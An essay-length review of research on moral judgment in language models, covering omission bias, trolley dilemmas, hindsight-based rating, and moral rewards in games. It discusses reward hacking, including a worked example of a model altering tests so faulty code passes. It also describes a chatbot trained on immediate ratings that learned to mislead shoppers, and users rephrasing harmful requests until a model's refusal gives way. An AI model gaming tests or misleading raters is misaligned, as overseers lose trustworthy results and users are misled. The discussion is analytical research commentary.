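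The wider results give this explanation only limited support. Of 517 cases that began with two "no" answers, 270 became consistent after step-by-step thinking, 174 stayed the same, and 73 changed to two "yes" answers, or action bias. Language about principles appeared in 61 per cent of the cases that became consistent and in 62 per cent of those that changed to action bias. Asking for a principle first also raised the smaller Llama model's omission bias rate from 0.49 to 0.90.

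These shifts, like verdicts that change with the format of the reply, can't come from a fixed stored rating alone. Omission bias depends at least partly on how the model reaches its answer, so measuring it from a single quick reply may misrepresent what the model learned in training.

### The same verdicts for different reasons

Outside omission bias, models often reach the same verdicts as people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with human annotators on 500 short moral questions, each judged by three people from a pool of five, who also gave their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of questions. On everyday wrongs they matched it 91 to 94 per cent of the time, as a fairly faithful copy would.

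The reasons differed more. For everyday wrongs, annotators and models could select several principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.42 for pairs of annotators, 0.69 for pairs of the three leading models, and 0.35 for an annotator paired with a model. The leading models agreed with one another much more than the annotators did. A majority vote would have this effect because it removes individual variation, but similar tuning at different companies would too.

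Questions about excuses offer a better test. In one, a driver refuses to pay a toll "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common classification, at 38 per cent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. A vote among people like these annotators would have made "irrelevant" more common, not less. Machidon and colleagues describe the models as reacting to the moral charge of the whole scene instead of judging how the excuse relates to the duty.

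The five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, though, and the writers of the training text may moralize more than they do. The stated reasons also may not have produced the verdicts. With those reservations, the comparison suggests that a model can copy people's conclusions more accurately than the distinctions behind them. A model that condemned the stolen car but missed the question about the toll might therefore misjudge new cases in which an irrelevant excuse involves nothing immoral.

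*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* found another departure from human judgments. It had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short vignettes, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative US sample. The models ranked the different kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated cruelty, unfairness and infringements of liberty more severely, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less severely. For example, they were harsher on laughing at a student who forgets her lines, and more lenient on joking with competitors about one's own company's bad year. Among almost every developer's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human ratings.

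If more capable models copied the general public more faithfully, the larger models should have moved closer to its views. Sharpening could explain part of the pattern if Americans already rated the first group of offences as worse, but only a vignette-by-vignette comparison would show this. The models may also be faithfully copying different people, since those who write most of the internet are not a representative sample of Americans. Omission bias fell with size on OMIT, so larger models can become more consistent while moving further from average human opinion.

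### The lever and the push

The trolley cases can test whether a model exaggerates the majority view or has a general tilt towards inaction, because most people favour action in the switch case. In Railton's polls, 30 per cent favour inaction in the switch case and 70 per cent do in the footbridge case, which correspond to the last and first rows of the first table. A model that exaggerated the majority view would choose to flip the switch 99 per cent of the time and to push 1 per cent. A model with a general tilt towards inaction would choose to flip it only 28 per cent of the time and to push 7 per cent.

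Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put both cases to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 42 per cent of the time and never recommended pushing. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, recommended pulling the lever 99 per cent of the time and pushing 40 per cent. Pfeffer and colleagues saw evidence of a shift towards utilitarian answers and asked whether better reasoning might make models more susceptible to moral arithmetic.

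In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four models and varied the wording. GPT-4o often refused or gave no clear answer to the original prompt, which only named each dilemma and asked "Should I…?" Answers were clearer with two other versions, one that described the case in full and one that asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

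| Model | Lever, described | Push, described | Lever permissible | Push permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 71% | 100% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 94% | 43% | 97% | 9% |

GPT-4o's answers are almost exactly what we would expect if it exaggerated the majority's preferences. The lever results are also strong evidence against a uniform tilt towards inaction, which would have made all four models reluctant to pull the lever. They don't rule out a tilt in less familiar dilemmas, because the trolley problem is famous and the models may be repeating a verdict they have read many times. Pfeffer and colleagues cite a similar result from a study by Takemoto on dilemmas about self-driving cars, where most models' answers showed the same preferences as people's, such as saving more lives over fewer,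 but in a more extreme form.

The reasoning models' answers about pushing fit neither account. A majority vote and a tilt towards inaction would both lead a model to refuse to push, yet o3-mini favoured pushing 71 per cent of the time when the prompt described the case. These models must be doing something other than repeating the majority's verdict, although the wording of the question still mattered a great deal. GPT-4o-mini's 92 per cent is difficult to interpret, because Himmelreich found that the model also answered "yes" to a version of the lever question that reversed what "yes" meant. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original lever prompt fell from 30 per cent on 5 March 2026 to 14 per cent nine days later. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could also change models' choices.

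More recent models agree on most dilemmas. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with their reasoning mode on and off. Madur had expected the models to agree on the switch case and disagree on cases like the footbridge. With reasoning off, all five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and the other 21 were mostly cases moral philosophers already dispute. Turning reasoning on changed between 1 and 9 per cent of a model's verdicts. The models then agreed somewhat more on the disputed cases, but this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

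Sharpening can produce disagreement like that seen on a fifth of the scenarios, so this disagreement isn't clear evidence against a shared majority lean. If people are almost evenly divided, one model may learn from text that favours an act by 52 to 48 and another from text that opposes it by the same margin. Exaggerating these small differences would push the two models towards opposite verdicts. Telling whether this happened would require human answers to the same scenarios.

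These results rule out strictly faithful copying, although training seems to preserve people's verdicts on everyday wrongs fairly well. Sharpening best explains the lever results and GPT-4o's refusal to push. It can't explain the results on collective action problems, where people had no lean towards inaction to exaggerate, and it doesn't easily explain why models moralize excuses that people call irrelevant. Added distortion better explains those results and the differences between versions of Llama 3.1, but it must vary with the type of question, since a uniform distortion would have stopped models from pulling the lever. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between models and between dilemmas.

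### What inconsistency proves

A model that answers "no" to leaving the meeting and "no" to staying in it is mistaken on any moral theory, because it has rejected both available options. The OMIT pairs are less clear-cut. In one of them, someone has promised to repay money they owe a relative. A model might answer "no" to starting the repayment and "no" to cancelling one that is already due to go through. Someone who cares about the promise would start the payment and let it go through, while someone who cares more about their own finances would not start it and would cancel one already due. The model's answers fit neither priority, which suggests that it is responding to the default and not to the promise or the money.

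The footbridge case can have the same structure. In an invented second version, a stranger is about to push the man, and the question is whether to stop the stranger. Someone who thinks deliberate killing is wrong even when it saves five people would refuse to push and would stop the stranger, while someone who only counts deaths would push and let the stranger push. If a model answers "no" to both questions, its answers fit neither view. If one of these views is right, one of the answers is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether it is the refusal to push or the refusal to intervene. Omission bias in models is therefore not evidence that a constraint against killing is mistaken.

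The two "no" answers are also consistent under the moral view that people must not kill but have no duty to prevent a killing that will save more lives. Lee and colleagues exclude this view by assuming that anyone who applies a moral theory consistently will prefer the same outcome in both versions. They do say their score doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. A high score is a sign of error only where the difference between doing something and letting it happen doesn't matter, which is much more plausible for a scheduled bank transfer than for a death.

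The inconsistency does show that a model's objection can be poor evidence about outcomes. On the OMIT pairs, models that answered directly said "no" to both versions 30 per cent of the time and were consistent 64 per cent of the time. If the consistent answers were evenly divided between acting and not acting, a model that said "no" to the first version would also say "no" to the second about half the time. In those cases, the model opposes whichever action the question proposes, so its objection is no evidence of which outcome is better.

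A bias like this could still be useful. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests that whether to keep a bias in a model could depend on how well the bias works in practice. Advising inaction might prevent harm when a model knows someone's situation only from a short message and an intervention would be hard to undo. It might also lead to deaths when someone needs an urgent operation that nobody has scheduled. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need to know what happened when people took the advice, and neither Cheung and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues collected that information.

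## Can a model correct an aversion it has inherited?

People can keep correcting their aversions through experience, but a language model finishes training with whatever aversions it learned from its sources, so it needs another way to identify mistaken ones. It might reason from what it has learned about consequences. Developers might also retrain it on ratings that people give after seeing how its advice turned out, or on rewards for its own actions.

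### Reasoning from known consequences

Greene imagines three rats that have lost interest in food but still feel an urge to press the lever that delivers it. One says that it presses out of duty, and another says that pressing is what a virtuous rat does. The third notices that pressing does no one any good, and stops. It still feels the urge to press, so its cached value hasn't changed, but it no longer acts on that value.

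A model could correct an inherited aversion by comparing it with what it has read about the act's consequences. Suppose it has picked up an aversion to autopsies from old texts that condemn them as desecration, and has also read medical reports of what autopsies revealed. Those reports are second-hand knowledge too, but they can still expose an error if the people who wrote them were not the people who condemned autopsies.

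In the running example, an aversion that arises for 80 per cent of harmful acts and 20 per cent of harmless ones raises an even chance of harm to 80 per cent. Suppose the model then checks the aversion against its knowledge of consequences, which points to harm for 70 per cent of harmful acts and 30 per cent of harmless ones, with errors independent of the aversion's. The chance of harm rises to about 90 per cent if this knowledge also points to harm, and falls to about 63 per cent if it doesn't. But if the writers who condemned the act also supplied the account of its consequences, the check may only repeat the aversion, and the chance should stay near 80 per cent.

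Reasoning of this kind can correct a model's mistakes about what the text shows, but it cannot account for harms that nobody wrote down. It also changes the model's verdict in only one conversation, and the next starts with the same aversion unless developers train the model on the conclusions of that reasoning.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove bad intuitions either. Greene points out that unless the reasoner understands how its intuitions tend to go wrong, deliberation may just produce a compromise between good and bad ones, or let a strong bad one dominate. In the OMIT test, for example, asking a model to reason after it had given a first answer made its omission bias worse.

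De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether training a model to argue well would make it judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them, though the program could not determine which duty should take priority. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and its preferences served as the reward. The untrained model was a reasonable judge of argument quality, agreeing with human raters on 78.5 per cent of the pairs of human-written arguments for which it gave a consistent preference.

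Training made the model more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. It also accepted a user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 per cent of replies instead of 5.2 per cent, and sided with both parties to a conflict about as often as before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the premise that takes the least effort to find, which is the one in the prompt.

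The experiment used one small model, with one training run for each version of the method, and fables are a poor substitute for real moral decisions. The drop in accuracy was also small. But the reward depended entirely on how the arguments compared, so the model could not have learned from outcomes that a persuasive argument was wrong. Greater consistency is therefore not evidence that a model has corrected its aversions, as its contradictions may only have become harder to detect.

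### Ratings given after the outcome

An outcome could have that effect if raters saw it before they judged the advice. Liang and colleagues used this idea in their shopping experiment, where a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead shoppers. A chatbot can change what raters expect but not the outcome itself, so it has much less to gain from misleading raters who already know the outcome.

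The researchers trained small models in three settings (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course), using 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations in each. A larger language model simulated the customer and the outcome, and supplied the ratings. The only human participants were 200 people who used one of two shopping chatbots at the end of the study.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
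|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their immediate ratings could not have shown which one gave better advice. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a general test of whether models make things up, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight scored 0.50.

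Moral aversions would be harder to correct this way. The shopping environment had a hidden table of every product's features, which settled whether a purchase met the shopper's needs. Nobody has such a table for lying to a friend, so a simulator would have to rely on what people have written about lies, and those accounts may over-represent the lies that end badly. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the chatbot's own picture of the world, because the chatbot's answer doesn't affect the errors in that picture. Hindsight therefore removes a reason to mislead the rater, but it doesn't correct the errors.

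Another difficulty is that hindsight is better at correcting a model that approves of too much than one that is averse to too much. In the test with people, buyers found out whether their product was suitable, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. Similarly, if a model advises against an act and the person takes the advice, no outcome follows that could show the advice was wrong. A simulator could show what would have happened if the person had gone ahead, but the correction would then depend entirely on the simulator.

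The person who rates the outcome may also be the wrong judge. A shopper bears most of the cost of a bad purchase, but someone who successfully lies to his brother on a model's advice may be satisfied with that advice. A model couldn't learn much about lying from ratings unless they included the brother's view.

### Moral rewards in games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small model on the results of its own choices. It played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other gets none. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't simply recall what people have written about the game. In some runs its opponent was another model in training.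 In others the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

The researchers compared several rewards. Selfish training rewarded the model's own points, and utilitarian training rewarded the two players' combined points. Rule-based training subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against a player who had just cooperated. This penalty applied whatever the move led to, so it taught an aversion to a type of act without feedback about outcomes.

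Against tit-for-tat, utilitarian and rule-based training both produced a cooperative model, while selfish training produced one that defected. The researchers also trained some models on a selfish reward and switched to a moral one halfway through. These models partly unlearned their selfish strategy, and in later tests they played much like models trained only on the moral reward. So reward can change a model's habits, at least when they came from recent training of the same kind. An aversion learned from a vast amount of human text may be harder to change.

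The utilitarian model then failed in a test game where the players' combined score was 2 if both cooperated, 8 if both defected and 0 if they chose differently. The model went on cooperating almost all the time, even though the prompt listed all the payoffs. If its opponent chose each move half the time, cooperating would bring an average combined score of 1 per round, while defecting would bring 4.

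The model was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating adds 2 points to the combined score whatever the other player does, so it had never met a case in which cooperating gave a lower combined score than defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it learned a bias towards cooperation, though they add that it may simply have been unable to consider its opponent's previous move. If they are right about the bias, a first-hand cache learned from a reward that matched the intended value still gave the wrong answer in an unfamiliar case. Greene expects human intuitions about the footbridge to fail in the same way.

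The models may not have learned about cooperation itself. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models kept to the labels they had learned, so the selfish model looked moral and the others looked worse. With two new labels, their strategies mostly carried over, but Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have matched the new labels to the old ones by their order. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral lesson had generalized.

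Whether such simulated outcomes count as experience depends on what the model is supposed to have learned. The points were real results within the game, and the model earned them itself. But the researchers set the points, so the model can't learn from them how betrayal affects people. A trainee pilot can learn to land a plane in a simulator because engineers have checked the simulator against real planes. A moral simulator would need a similar check against what happens to real people.

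Practice may add little to instruction when developers already know a game's payoffs, because they can teach the best move directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used a formula to work out what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o on those answers. The model never had to play for a reward. Playing the game supplies new moral evidence only if its outcomes contain information that the developers did not have and the training text did not include.

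### When the reward is a bad trainer

Some training already lets models learn first-hand, for example from whether the programs they write pass automatic tests. But the score used in such training measures only success at the task, not whether the model was honest or its work hurt anyone. By Greene's standard, training on such a score can be bad, because it may reward behavior that the people who rely on the model would reject.

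The clearest case is reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by altering the tests so that a faulty program passes. Suppose a model has learned from human text that cheating is wrong, and it cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts. Cheating always passes the tests, and honest work passes 40 per cent of the time. In each round of training, developers keep the attempts that passed and train the model to imitate them. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 cheats and 3,960 honest programs pass, so cheating makes up about 2.5 per cent of what the model imitates. If the pass rates stay the same, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of 2.5 each round. The model cheats about half the time after five rounds and 99 per cent of the time after ten.

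In this example the inherited aversion was right, and learning from outcomes removed it. The result depends on how developers grade cheating. If they caught and failed four-fifths of the attempts to cheat, cheating would pass 20 per cent of the time. The odds that the model cheats would then halve each round, and the same procedure would strengthen the aversion.

The selfish model in Tennant and colleagues' experiment shows that training on a reward can fail to achieve the reward's intended goal. In any single round, defecting earns one more point than cooperating. But a tit-for-tat opponent answers defection with defection, so a player who always defects soon gets 1 point per round, while one who always cooperates gets 3. The model learned to defect anyway, probably because its training credited each move only with its immediate payoff.

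Tennant and colleagues also gave the models a prompt that mentioned a game and the other player's last move but listed no payoffs. The selfish model still answered cooperation with the move that seemed to stand for defection more often than chance. They conclude that selfishness learned in one situation can appear in others, but the order of the labels might also explain the result.

A model can also act against an aversion without further training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language model agents in repeated games where moral norms conflicted with their own gain. The agents often failed to follow the norm even when the prompt made the moral context explicit, especially when they had more to lose by following it. A reward for task success would strengthen this tendency.

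Preference tuning relies on a scoring network that stands in for human raters, and this network can also go wrong. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) investigates emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. It compares language models with a scoring network trained on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. On open-ended questions, none of the language models showed nearly as much misalignment as the scoring network, which suggests that scoring networks are more vulnerable. A misaligned scoring network could pass its errors on to every model that developers tune with it.

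A better trainer would score a model partly on what happens to other people. Tennant and colleagues note that their utilitarian reward works only if the points each player received are known or can be estimated reliably. Their rule against betraying a cooperator requires only remembering the other player's last move. Outside a game, rules are therefore much easier to reward than outcomes, because it is much harder to find out how a move affected everyone than to record it. Some outcomes are also unacceptable as training material. Liang and colleagues turned to simulation partly because exposing people to real consequences raises ethical difficulties, which would be far greater for violence than for shopping.

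### Cases that human experience does not cover

Even a model that had copied every human aversion perfectly would face situations that people have not, because language models have roles that no person has had. Whether a learner has the good data that Greene requires depends on the cases it will meet later.

One difference is scale. Suppose a reassuring half-truth seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A doctor who tells it 1,000 times over a career has about a 90 per cent chance of never seriously harming anyone. Most doctors would conclude from experience that the half-truth is safe, and a model that learned from their writing would have no aversion to it. If the model told it to ten million people, about 1,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

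Scale can also change an act's consequences. A patient who catches a doctor in a small lie may stop trusting that doctor. If millions of people discover that a widely used model tells such lies, they may stop believing accurate medical advice as well. People's aversion to small lies reflects what happens when individuals tell them, so it may be too weak for a system that talks to millions.

Other inherited aversions may be too strong, or may not give a clear answer. People learn not to read each other's letters partly because a reader might gossip or take advantage. Those reasons may have little bearing on a program that scans messages for fraud and keeps no record of them. Human norms of confidentiality developed among separate people, so they don't determine what two copies of one model may share if one advises the buyer of a house and the other advises the seller.

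But scale could make some errors easier to correct. A developer who followed up ten million conversations could detect a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, which no single doctor could do. The model would usually learn nothing, because the conversation ends before the harm occurs. Someone would have to collect the outcomes, with the patients' consent, and use them in later training.

### Stable aversions and unchecked calculation

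Calculating the consequences can go wrong, even in unfamiliar cases, where it might seem the better method. Greene says that even a consequentialist should probably rely on good moral habits most of the time, and he points out that every step in working out consequences is another chance to make a mistake. If a calculation has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

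A model that usually judges correctly can still be bad at identifying rare exceptions. In 1,000 situations where a model could deceive someone for what looks like a good reason, deception might do more good than harm in only ten. A model that judges each situation correctly 95 per cent of the time would deceive people in about 9 or 10 of the justified cases, but also in about 50 of the other 990. A model with a fixed aversion would miss all ten exceptions but avoid those 50 mistakes. The fixed aversion therefore produces better results unless a justified deception does more than about five times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

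This argument depends on exceptions being rare and on the model being unable to identify them reliably. The aversion need not have come from the model's own experience. The argument doesn't apply to the footbridge case, where the rescue is guaranteed, but a deployed model never has such a guarantee.

The aversion does have to be stable, and models' verdicts often aren't. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites research in which models gave inconsistent verdicts on the same dilemma from one attempt to the next, and describes models that act as agents as particularly vulnerable. If a model's aversion fails in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who rephrases a harmful request 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' training doesn't solve this problem, because it made the model steadier when the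 options were reordered but more willing to accept a user's account of the situation. Someone trying to get around an aversion is much more likely to invent a good reason than to reorder the options.

Stability also has a drawback, because a model that always refuses an act can't find out that the act is harmless. The third rat avoids this problem. She knows that her feelings are usually worth heeding, so she hesitates, but she overrides this one because she can see that pressing the lever achieves nothing. A model could likewise keep its aversion as the default while people test possible exceptions on a small scale, where they can observe the results and undo any harm. Such tests are feasible for an aversion to scanning messages, but not for an aversion to killing.
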